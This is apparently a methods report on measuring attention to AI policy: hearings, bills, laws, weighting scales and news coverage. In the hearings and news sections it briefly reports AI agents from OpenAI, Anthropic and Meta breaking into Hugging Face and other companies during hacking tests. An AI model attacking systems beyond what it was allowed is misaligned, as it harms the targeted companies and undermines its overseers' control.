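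### What committees do with hearings

Hearings also differ in purpose and in the range of views they include. Lewallen and colleagues sorted the hearings they studied by whether they were held to assess if a problem needed action, to examine how an existing policy was working, or to weigh a proposed solution. They also separated "positional" hearings, which presented one side of a debate, from "exploratory" ones, which presented several sides or neutral analysis. They classed a hearing as exploratory if even one witness disagreed with the rest.

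On average, 44% of hearings considered a solution and 69% were exploratory. For science and technology, the figures were 31% and 71%. Over the four decades, attention to solutions fell significantly in 12 of the 19 policy areas compared. It fell fastest in science and technology, by about four percentage points with each two-year Congress. At that rate, the share of hearings that considered solutions would have dropped from well over half to almost none over the period. But the trend is based on only 309 hearings, so its exact size is doubtful.

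The data end in 2010, long before Congress took much interest in AI. But if about 31% of the roughly 26 AI hearings in 2025 examined a proposed solution, that would be only eight hearings. This matters for the substitutes formula because a hearing that only establishes that AI is powerful does little of the work a donor might otherwise fund, though it may persuade members to take up the subject later.

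One-sided hearings can fail to examine a bill properly. By one account, the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on a 2015 bill against human trafficking featured four senators and four campaigners. All eight supported the bill, and none discussed its text in much detail. Democrats didn't notice that it restricted spending on abortion services until it was about to reach the floor. The Senate eventually passed it 99–0, after a dispute that also delayed a vote on the nominee for attorney general. In a simple count, this hearing would carry the same weight as any other.

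The average number of witnesses per hearing also fell in 16 of the 19 areas. Science and technology was one of the three exceptions, but AI hearings now take place in many fields. If committees keep inviting fewer people to each hearing, a count of witnesses will understate the growth in hearings. Recording the number of hearings as well as the number of witnesses avoids this problem.

Leach's six hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. She classified the witnesses and analysed how they described AI and the government's role in it. She argues that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that they used their accounts of AI to present some forms of regulation as reasonable and others as infeasible or even anti-American.

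That seems inconsistent with the AI Index chart, in which industry accounts for 27% of the witnesses in the same Congress. The six hearings may have been unusual, or the two sources may classify witnesses differently, for instance when someone has recently left an AI company. Leach is also a critic of the industry and regards "AI" as partly a marketing term, so another reader might interpret the same testimony more favourably. Still, her study is a good reason to read a sample of transcripts before counting hearings as a resource for safety, since fifteen hours of testimony could make regulation less likely.

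Leach chose early hearings because she thinks people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it is new. If she is right, a hearing in 2023 may have mattered more than one in 2026, and counting them equally would hide this. Nobody knows how much more, so it seems better to report each year separately than to invent a correction.

### Hearings and inquiries in 2026

The AI Index series stops at the start of 2026, so a researcher making an estimate later in the year has to extend it by hand. In March 2026 the Senate held a hearing on AI with the phrase "Less Hype, More Help" in its title. The phrase contains none of the Index's example keywords, so a keyword search would find the hearing only through the rest of its title or its description. This problem is common with recent hearings, because a researcher may have little more than a committee's announcement to search.

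Inquiries are harder to include in a count. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Investigators can spend months on letters, documents and interviews without holding a hearing. A count of hearings would leave out this work, even though an unauthorized attack on a company by AI agents is much closer to catastrophic risk than most of what Congress discusses.

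The best solution is a separate list of inquiries, with the date each began, who leads it and what it concerns. If an inquiry later leads to a hearing, the researcher should link the two, since some of the same staff time went into both. An estimate could also give figures with and without the months after the breach.

### Mentions in other parliaments

Few countries have hearings data as detailed as those for Congress. To compare more countries, Stanford HAI's AI Index searched parliamentary records for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2025 edition covers 73 countries plus Hong Kong and Macao. Mentions rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

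A "mention" here means a legislative session whose record contains the phrase at least once. A session counts once whether a minister uses the phrase in passing or members debate AI all day. The count therefore shows how widely the subject comes up, but is a poor guide to how much time it gets. It also cannot rise any further once AI comes up at every session, however long the debates become.

Earlier editions used different rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 1,247 mentions for 2022 and 2,175 for 2023. The 2025 edition describes the effect of its new method as minor, but its total for 2023 is 28% lower. Comparing the old figure for 2023 with the new one for 2024 would suggest that attention fell by 13%, when by a consistent method it rose.

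The 2026 edition does not continue the series. Its policy chapter counts laws, regulations and witnesses in Congress instead, so there is no comparable worldwide figure for 2025. A researcher could repeat the search, but would first need to reproduce the 2024 total to be sure of using the same rules.

### Ministers and Hansard

The United Kingdom had 710 mentions from 2016 to 2024, or about 79 a year. This was the second-highest total, after Spain's 1,200 and just ahead of Ireland's 659. The total does not separate ministers from other members, or statements from questions. A more useful count would start from Hansard, which is the official record of what members of both Houses say and also includes written statements and answers.

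Suppose that on one day the prime minister mentions AI in an answer about hospitals, the technology secretary makes a statement on AI safety and takes questions for 45 minutes, and ministers answer ten written questions about AI. This would be one mention under the AI Index's method. Counting each item separately would give twelve, and measuring time in the chamber would give about 45 minutes, nearly all from the statement.

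Ministerial statements should have their own column. A government decides when to make one, and departmental officials have to prepare it and agree the wording with colleagues. A statement therefore shows more reliably than a backbencher's speech that people with the power to act are spending time on the subject. But a government can also make one to announce investment in data centres, or because opponents have forced it to respond to a scandal, so each statement needs a topic code and a note of what prompted it.

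A single member can submit dozens of written questions with little effort, so a surge may reflect one person's enthusiasm. Counting how many different members asked about AI reduces this problem. If 40 questions come from two members one year and 30 come from 25 members the next, the number of questions has fallen but interest has spread.

Time in the chamber is limited, so the AI statement's share can be calculated by dividing its 45 minutes by the length of the sitting. Written questions have no fixed limit, so the natural comparison is with all the questions members asked that year. Adding minutes and questions together would require a weight for each, and it is better to keep them in separate columns until there is a good reason to choose particular weights.

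## Counting bills and laws and weighting them by their effect

Stanford HAI counts 25 AI laws passed by the United States from 2016 to 2025. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts 147 AI enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025, about half as long a period. Both counts can be right because an "enactment" in the larger one is often a single section of a law.

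### Laws and sections of laws

Stanford HAI counts a law once, however many of its provisions concern AI. The Observatory's archive, AGORA, lists each AI-focused section or title of a longer law separately. This difference matters most for the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set policy for the armed forces and authorise their spending. They supplied 111 of the 147 enactments, and 19 other laws supplied the remaining 36. Congress passed five defence acts in that period, so the 147 enactments came from about 24 laws. Even if both counted whole laws, the two lists would differ, because they cover different years and AGORA includes AI provisions in laws on subjects such as airport operations.

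The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, counts as one law under Stanford HAI's rule. Even people who count parts of laws disagree about which parts concern AI. *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4* (Emerging Technology Observatory) lists 37 AI-related sections in the act, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions.

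The unit of counting can also change which year looks busiest. Among the defence acts in AGORA, the one for fiscal year 2023 has the largest share of AI documents, but it counts the same as the others if each act is counted once.

Leaving out the defence acts would be a mistake because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place within them, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). But neither unit measures importance. One AGORA entry requires the Pentagon to design a pilot programme for aerial refuelling, and another sets up an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency. The second part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis found that most of the 147 enactments commission studies, assess impacts, fund activities, bring people together or call for more governance documents. Very few place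 concrete requirements on AI systems.

Consequence weights make an enacted, binding law count for more than an introduced bill or a speech. They are suitable for estimating how much policymaking governments have already done, but not how busy legislators have been, because a failed bill can take as much staff time as a successful one.

### Scoring how far bills get

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman devised the Legislative Effectiveness Score to compare members of Congress. As Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* explains, it follows each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and becoming law. Commemorative bills, such as those renaming a building, have a weight of 1. Substantive bills have a weight of 5, and substantive bills that are also significant have a weight of 10. If a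 member has C, S and SS bills of these three kinds at a given stage, then:

member's share of the stage = (C + 5S + 10SS) ÷ (the same sum for all members)

score = (N ÷ 5) × (sum of the member's five shares)

N is the number of members, and multiplying by N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1.

The formula doesn't weight the stages separately, but later stages count for more because fewer bills reach them. In a typical Congress, members introduce 10,000 bills and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. If every bill were of the same kind, introducing one would earn 1/10,000 of the credit at the first stage. Getting one enacted would earn 1/300 of the credit at the last stage, about 33 times as much, plus credit for the stages in between. The real ratio differs between the House and the Senate, which are scored separately.

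This ratio is a useful starting point, but it measures how rarely bills pass, not what they do. A law that orders a study of AI could be as hard to pass as one that requires companies to report accidents. The label "significant" also depends on press coverage. For Congresses up to 2014, a bill qualified if the year-end *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* wrote about it, and later bills mostly qualified by being mentioned repeatedly in the same publisher's magazine. An estimate that used this label as a weight and then added news coverage would count some articles twice.

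### Asking observers which laws mattered

Other researchers rely on informed opinion. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew defined important laws as "both innovative and consequential", or thought likely to be consequential when they passed. He searched first through accounts written at the time and then through later policy histories. The first search, with later updates, identified 216 of nearly 17,000 laws from 1947 to 1994, or about 1.3%.

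Lists like this depend heavily on who draws them up. Mayhew named two important laws for 1981, while a list by another author named six. Clinton and Lapinski (2006), in *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, therefore combined 20 such ratings with a statistical model from educational testing. The model treats laws like students and raters like exam questions of varying difficulty:

probability that a rater mentions a law = F((z − τ) ÷ σ)

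Here z is the law's significance, τ is the rater's threshold for mentioning a law, σ is how erratic the rater's judgments are, and F converts the result into a probability. Suppose z and σ are both 1 and the rater's errors follow a normal curve. A generous rater with a threshold of 0 would mention the law 84% of the time, and a strict one with a threshold of 2 would mention it 16% of the time. A mention by the strict rater is therefore stronger evidence that a law is significant.

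Raters mentioned only 3,591 of the 37,766 laws that Congress passed from 1877 to 1994. To estimate the rest, the model also uses facts about each law, such as how many pages of the *Congressional Record* concern it and whether the two chambers needed a conference committee. An estimate that counts debates separately will count the same debates twice unless its weights leave these facts out.

The scores also can't serve directly as weights. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a law with a score of 2 isn't twice as significant as a law with a score of 1, and many laws score below zero. A researcher could instead ask panelists how many ordinary AI laws they would give up to keep a particular one, which would at least produce ratios.

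Grading laws more finely by significance can overturn a conclusion. Mayhew had found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled it and the presidency as when one party controlled both. In *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, Howell, Adler and colleagues sorted laws into four grades of significance and concluded that he got this result by combining kinds of law that followed different patterns.

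### Bills that pass inside other bills

Many proposals become law as part of someone else's bill. *More Effective Than We Thought*, by Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, calls these hitchhikers, and LegBranch estimates that they make up about half of all the bills that become law. If about 300 bills pass on their own and about as many pass inside others, a bill's chance of success is closer to 6% than 3%. This estimate still leaves out bills that were only partly copied into another law.

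Inserting one bill's text into another can also disguise what a law is about. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 900-page health law of 2010, began as a seven-page measure on mortgage help for service personnel. Similarly, a researcher who tracked only bills with "artificial intelligence" in their titles could count one as a failure even though Congress had enacted its text in a defence act.

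Since 2021, the Legislative Effectiveness Score has given sponsors credit when a substantial part of their text becomes law elsewhere. The Center for Effective Lawmaking compares five-word sequences:

similarity = sequences that both texts share ÷ distinct sequences in the two texts together

If a bill with 1,000 distinct sequences goes word for word into a law with 100,000, the similarity is only 1%. The centre's method therefore also considers the bill's length, among other things. The old and new scores correlate at about 0.9 in the House and 0.97 or more in the Senate, so the correction changes most members' scores modestly. The correction probably matters more for AI, because so much AI law passes through the defence acts. When a researcher finds a match, the bill should count as enacted and the matching section of the defence act should not count again.

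### What a speech is worth

There is a good argument for counting some speeches, even though they aren't binding. A speech takes time, and a legislator who contradicts her party or her donors in one can lose their support. Economists call this a costly signal. Legislators who don't mean what they say are less likely to give up the time or risk the support, so those who do reveal something about their priorities.

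Listeners can still disagree about what it reveals when people speak against their own interests. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed slowing AI development, apparently against their commercial interests. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump replied by asking when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He took their apparent willingness to act against their interests as a reason for suspicion.

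Most speeches carry much less political risk. A legislator who tells a worried audience that AI needs guardrails doesn't have to vote for any. Even a politically risky speech is more useful as evidence about tractability than as a substitute for a law. When House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, his remark was probably more informative than a dozen speeches by junior members, because the Speaker largely controls what reaches the floor. But it was a reason to expect less legislation, so it would be wrong to count it as progress.

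We can weight a speech by its chance of leading to a law. If 3% of bills pass, an average bill is worth about 3% of the law it would create. If one serious speech in 20 leads to a bill that nobody would otherwise have introduced, a serious speech is worth a twentieth of that, or about 0.15% of a law. The one in 20 is a guess, but even if every such speech led to a bill, the weight would be only about 3%.

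### A scale from speech to enforced duty

The scale below has five levels and two possible sets of weights. The numbers are judgments, not measurements.

| Level | What qualifies | Flat weights | Steep weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | A speech or ministerial statement in favour of action | 1 | 0.1 |
| Introduced bill | A text formally before a legislature | 5 | 1 |
| Voluntary accord | Commitments that companies sign but no court can enforce | 10 | 5 |
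| Enacted duty | A binding law or order, even if it has not yet taken effect | 30 | 50 |
| Enforced duty | A binding rule in force that officials check or penalise people for breaking | 50 | 100 |

The steep weights make a bill worth 2% of an enacted duty and a speech worth 0.2%, close to the calculation above. The flat weights suit someone who thinks speeches and failed bills gradually make later laws possible. Under either set, a law that only commissions a study should count about as much as an introduced bill, since it requires nothing of AI developers. That rule alone would remove most of the weight from AGORA's 147 enactments.

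An accord could be worth more than a bill if the companies do what they promised, or less than nothing if legislators treat it as a reason not to pass a law. Five or ten points is a compromise between these possibilities.

### Placing real measures on the scale

California's SB 53 counts as an enacted duty. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the state laws in force since January 1, 2026. It would count as an enforced duty once officials investigated or penalised a developer under it.

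New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models, also counts as an enacted duty. AI Law Tracker gives its start date as January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, another safety law for these models, belongs in the same category until officials use it.

Trump signed the White House Accord of September 29, 2026 with six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

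Political attention to frontier AI in the United Kingdom has not gone beyond speech to bills or laws. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation.

### Laws that governments delay or reverse

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. His successor revoked it in January 2025, so it should count for all of 2024 but only about 5% of 2025. In general:

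score for a year = consequence weight × fraction of the year before repeal

The revocation itself should not add to the score. Yet Stanford HAI's tally of 58 federal AI regulations in 2025 includes orders meant to reduce regulation. It also includes an export-control rule for AI chips and model weights that the government published in January and rescinded in May. A researcher who treated all 58 as steps towards controlling AI would make 2025 look much stricter than it was.

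Colorado's AI Act never took effect at all. The governor signed it in May 2024, to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes what happened next:

- In August 2025, the legislature moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.
- In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court suspended enforcement that month.
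- On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement with more limited requirements.

The act was law for almost two years without binding anyone, although some companies may have prepared for it. An enacted duty that has not yet taken effect should therefore be weighted by the chance that it will. If that chance is 50%, the steep weight falls from 50 to 25.

Researchers can't rely on trackers to make these corrections. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, AI Law Tracker still listed Colorado's original act as enacted, with a start date of January 2027. It may have treated the replacement as an amendment.

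### How the weights change the ranking

Suppose that in 2026 officials in Washington made 100 speeches in favour of action on frontier AI, while officials in the UK made 45, those in California 20 and those in New York 10. These numbers are invented, but the other items in the example are real. They are two federal bills discussed below, the White House Accord, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| Place | Items | Flat score | Steep score |
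| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | 100 speeches, 2 bills, 1 accord | 120 | 17 |
| California | 20 speeches, 1 enacted duty | 50 | 52 |
| United Kingdom | 45 speeches | 45 | 4.5 |
| New York | 10 speeches, 1 enacted duty | 40 | 51 |

Washington ranks first under the flat weights and third under the steep ones, while New York rises from last to second. If the RAISE Act has only a 50% chance of surviving until it takes effect, New York's score under the steep weights falls to 26, still above Washington's. New York's position is therefore fairly secure under the steep weights, but the choice of weights matters more than anything else in the table.

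Weighting laws by their effect can change how states rank. By Stanford HAI's count, Utah enacted 24 AI laws from 2016 to 2025 and New York enacted 18. If the RAISE Act counts as ten laws and every other law counts as one, New York's total rises to at least 27 and passes Utah's. Montana's total includes a law that protects the right to use computing power and limits the state's ability to restrict it. A plain count treats this law like any other AI law.

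### Why many bills can produce little law

Stanford HAI counts 150 state AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking firm MultiState.ai, counts 144, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) put the number at roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*.

Counts of introduced bills vary even more. IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but its narrower count of bills aimed at the private sector was 589, up from 86 in 2023. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) uses NCSL's tracker to report that lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 more by March 20, 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*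 (2026) gives the newest total, more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

Only MultiState.ai's figures allow a clean comparison between bills and laws over two years:

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Share enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |

Bills rose 91% but laws only 45%. The extra bills still produced more law in 2025, but counting bills overstates the increase. The gap may have widened in 2026. About halfway through the year, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press says federal pressure against state AI laws may have deterred some states, though the total number of laws hadn't fallen dramatically. Engine, which speaks for startups, adds that legislation shifted from broad frameworks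 toward narrower rules for particular products.

The gap between bills introduced and bills enacted is wider in Congress. Wiseman says in UVA Batten School's *Scoring Effectiveness in Congress* that as few as 3–4% of bills become law in some Congresses. A member can introduce a bill without anyone else's agreement, but passing it takes committee time, floor time and votes in both chambers. When the number of bills surges, more of them compete for the same committee and floor time.

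One proposal can also become many bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a single 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. As one bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 bills from the package had passed the House Science Committee by September but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to rejoin the pieces for a vote in December, which would take the count of bills from one to 11 and back to one while the policy stayed largely the same.

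The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems. Both date from July. Several other proposals, including a permanent ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, had been announced but not introduced by mid-September. They should count as speeches until someone introduces them.

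A federal law could also reduce the number of state laws. One part of the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state rules on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office told Saxena that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If one federal duty replaced all three, the steep score would fall from 150 to 50, even though the new rules would cover the whole country. Any total that combines state and federal laws should therefore also weight each law by how many of the leading developers it covers.

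Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. If members reintroduce the same safety bills next year, researchers should link each one to its predecessor so that an old proposal doesn't count as new attention every two years.

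## Counting news coverage

Nobody keeps a complete list of news stories the way legislatures keep official records of their hearings and bills. A researcher measuring coverage of AI therefore has to choose the outlets, define what makes a story "about AI" and decide how to treat copies of the same article.

### A front-page codebook

Boydstun (2014), in *New York Times Front Page Dataset Policy Agendas Topics Codebook*, adapts the Comparative Agendas Project's topic codes from congressional hearings to newspaper stories. Coders follow these steps:

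1. Read the headline and the first three paragraphs, and no further.
2. Summarise the issue in a few words.
3. Decide whether the story belongs to a larger storyline, meaning something people would describe as "in the news".
4. Give the story one topic code, the same as every other story in that storyline.
5. Tick a box if the story concerns one of ten major issues that cut across topics, such as Hurricane Katrina.

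When a story fits two topics, coders ask which one an average reader would have in mind. For example, Boydstun expects most Enron stories to be about corporate mismanagement, even though crimes were central to the energy company's collapse.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would be hard to code. The first reports described a computer intrusion, which a coder might file under cyber-crime. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists several later disclosures: Anthropic's agents had broken into four other companies, Meta's into one, and OpenAI's into a German wiki and a major store of software code. By September the main issue was whether AI companies could control their agents. Boydstun tells coders to recode earlier stories when a storyline's real subject becomes clear, so the July count could change months later.

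None of the ten boxes is for AI, so a researcher would need to add two, matching the AI and risk labels suggested for hearings. The new boxes would also identify foreign news about AI, which the codebook files by country unless the United States is a major actor. Without them, a story about the European Union's AI law would be coded only as European affairs.

### Front pages, archives and outlets

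The *Times* front page carries between 5 and 12 stories a day. An editor who puts an AI story there has to leave another story out, so front-page space is scarce in the same way as a committee's hearing days. Online archives have no such limit, so AI's share of all stories is a better guide to priorities than the number of AI stories, as it is for hearings.

Front pages carry few stories about any one policy issue. A newspaper that runs eight front-page stories a day prints about 2,900 a year, so an issue that gets 1% of them gets 29. That is too few to divide by month and subject, so it makes sense to use front pages to measure priority and archives to find out what the stories were about.

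The choice of outlets matters just as much, and researchers don't always control it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language coverage in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They could download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. *Forbes* had more than twice as many articles in the sample as *The New York Times*. Such a sample may represent what people can read for free fairly well but be a poor guide to the coverage that reaches senators' offices.

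### Search terms and copies

Searching for "AI" also returns articles that mention people with the surname Ai or web addresses ending in ".ai", unless the search requires capital letters. "LLM" can mean a large language model or a law degree. Allaham and colleagues used 40 terms, including "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which would also match articles about headsets and missiles, so they had to remove irrelevant results afterward.

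The first search returned 921,057 links. Keeping only links to sites on a list of established news sources, which excluded aggregators and press-release services, removed 81% of them. Without this step, a researcher could count companies' announcements as journalism.

Duplicates also remain in the count when two respectable outlets publish the same piece. An essay on AI hype appears on the Reuters Institute's site and at Nieman Lab with slightly different punctuation, so a program that matched only identical text would count it twice. The five-word comparison that the Center for Effective Lawmaking uses on bills would detect the duplicate.

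Whether to remove duplicate articles depends on what the estimate is for. If forty newspapers print the same agency report, an estimate of how much work journalists do should count it once, because the newspapers did little reporting of their own. An estimate of what the public sees should count all forty printings, since the report reached forty sets of readers.

Separate articles about the same event are not necessarily duplicates. On September 16, 2026, Yaktu's *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026), a French news digest, grouped 150 sources from 66 outlets under one story about AI companies' plan for a joint oversight body. Depending on the unit, this was one storyline, 66 outlets or 150 items. Many of the items may have contained original reporting, so deleting 149 of them would be wrong. Giving the number of storylines as well as articles would show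 whether journalists were covering more subjects or writing more about one.

### How much coverage AI gets

The longest recent series comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. The study counted an article as being about AI risk if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words related to risk, such as "fear" or "threat". The share of such articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

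Other methods give much lower figures. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, collected 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets from 2022 to 2024. Articles about AI of any kind made up about 0.9% of what *The New York Times* published. The *Journal* is a business paper and its highest figure is for a later year, which may explain part of the gap.

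But Shen's rule also includes many articles about other things. An article about a chipmaker's AI sales would qualify if it also mentioned fears of a recession. Shen used a statistical model to sort the articles into 18 topics and reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each. Across four of the topics, only seven of the 80 articles reviewed discussed harm from AI. Shen dropped those topics from the later analysis, but the 7.70% still includes them, so it is best read as an upper limit.

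### What the stories are about

Allaham and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by type of risk. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the negative effects of AI in each article and sort them into seven categories. On a sample of 300 effects, its choices agreed well with the researchers' own labels, which they had assigned by hand. The table gives the five largest categories in the American articles. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several risks.

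| Category | Share of US articles reporting harm | What it mixes together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | Job losses, inequality, energy use, weak regulation, races between companies or states |
| Malicious use | 31% | Weapons and cyberattacks, but also scams, sexual deepfakes and propaganda |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Biased decisions and exposure to hateful content |
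| System safety and failures | 20% | Loss of control, but also unreliable or unexplained results |
| Misinformation | 20% | False answers and damage to shared facts |

None of these figures counts only stories about catastrophe. Right-leaning outlets had the highest share of articles on malicious use, at 43%, but some of those articles were complaints that the government would "make AI woke". On system safety, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about chatbots with weak safeguards. Rivalry between nations has no separate figure because the scheme groups it with jobs and the environment.

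The data still allow a rough upper limit on the share of news about extinction and loss of control. About 40% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded reported some harm, and if the American articles were typical, about 8% of AI articles mentioned system safety. AI made up 0.9% of the *Times*'s output, so the same rate there would give about seven articles in every 10,000. Including all the articles on malicious use would raise the limit to about 18. This calculation combines two different samples, but extinction and loss of control were clearly a tiny part of the news before 2025.

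Business coverage took up much more space. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that a frame centred on technology and markets dominated worldwide. Risk and ethics came second in Europe and North America, while Asian outlets gave more attention to education, applications and industry. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) also found that the *Times* and the *Journal* discussed social and economic effects most often.

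Statistical topic models can completely miss subjects that few articles cover. Shen's analysis compared the most common words in each topic with definitions of the seven categories and gave system safety a weight of zero, even though one of the *Journal* articles in the sample had a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction. Stories like this were probably too few to form their own topic. Classifying articles one by one, as with hearings, is a safer way to measure coverage of catastrophic risk.

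### Product launches and share prices

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 AI stories in a month, ten of them on catastrophic risk. The next month, a company launches a new model, and the paper adds 60 stories on the launch and 30 on its effect on share prices, but still publishes ten on catastrophic risk. AI coverage has risen 90%, but attention to the risk hasn't changed, and its share of AI coverage has fallen from 10% to about 5%.

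This probably happens often. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of the articles that Nguyen and Wischnewski classed as mainly about language models. Seven business titles, including *Forbes*, *Fortune* and CNBC, supplied 39% of the American articles in Allaham and colleagues' sample, even though it included only articles that reported some harm. Stock-market listings can have the same effect as launches. In September 2026, a *Wall Street Journal* article described OpenAI and Anthropic as close to selling shares to the public, as quoted in Kommersant's Russian digest of the world's press, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*.

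Boydstun's rule of one main subject per story helps here, because a story about a listing counts as business news even if it mentions extinction in passing. Recording who supplied each story would also help, because *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American dailies, found a more positive tone when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

Alarming stories can come from companies too. OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly announced the source of the July breach. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to the idea that the model had "gone rogue", which he thought shifted blame away from the company. He suggested that reporters on deadline might repeat such language uncritically. A count of stories containing "rogue AI" would partly measure how widely reporters had repeated a press release.

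### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first only experts and campaigners worry about it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and many lose interest. In the last stage, attention settles at a low level, with occasional revivals. This level is usually higher than before the alarm because new agencies and programmes keep working on the problem.

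AI seemed to reach the second stage in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes parents questioning a congressman about AI at a school hockey game. Nate Soares, who had given similar warnings for years, said the message "never broke containment until now". A documentary on the same risks had come out in March, and its director had expected a bigger impact.

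By late October some commentators were looking back critically. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that journalists had too readily accepted the industry's account of what the agents could do. One essay doesn't show that interest was falling. Downs also thought that issues fade faster when they stop producing exciting events, but AI companies had disclosed several new incidents since July.

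The studies with usable numbers end in 2025 or earlier, so a researcher has to count the weeks after the breach separately. Suppose a newspaper normally publishes 50 stories a month on AI risk, jumps to 400 in September and then settles at 80. Multiplying September by 12 gives 4,800 stories a year, almost four times the actual total of 1,280 for the year from September.

An error of this size affects the estimated value of a grant. If a field has $100 million in funding and attention worth another $100 million, using the September figure in the substitutes formula would overstate the attention as $375 million and cut the apparent value of an extra dollar by more than half. A typical month's coverage is a safer baseline, with the peak reported separately.

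### Media storms

Peaks can still have lasting effects. Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave (2014) studied "media storms", sudden surges that take up a large part of the news. They counted a surge as a storm if coverage of an issue rose by at least 150%, filled at least a fifth of the front page and lasted at least a week. On a front page with eight stories a day, a fifth is about 11 stories a week.

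Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues later compared American news coverage with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. Each extra story had a larger effect on hearings during a media storm than at other times. If coverage of AI follows the same pattern, spreading September's 400 stories evenly over a year would give the right total but understate their effect on Congress.

### Whether coverage leads legislatures

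Researchers test which comes first by asking whether past coverage helps to predict hearings. Let H be the number of hearings in a month and M the number of news stories:

H this month = a + b × H last month + c × M last month + error

If c is positive, months with more coverage tend to precede months with more hearings, even after allowing for the hearings already under way. Swapping H and M tests whether hearings precede coverage, which can be true at the same time.

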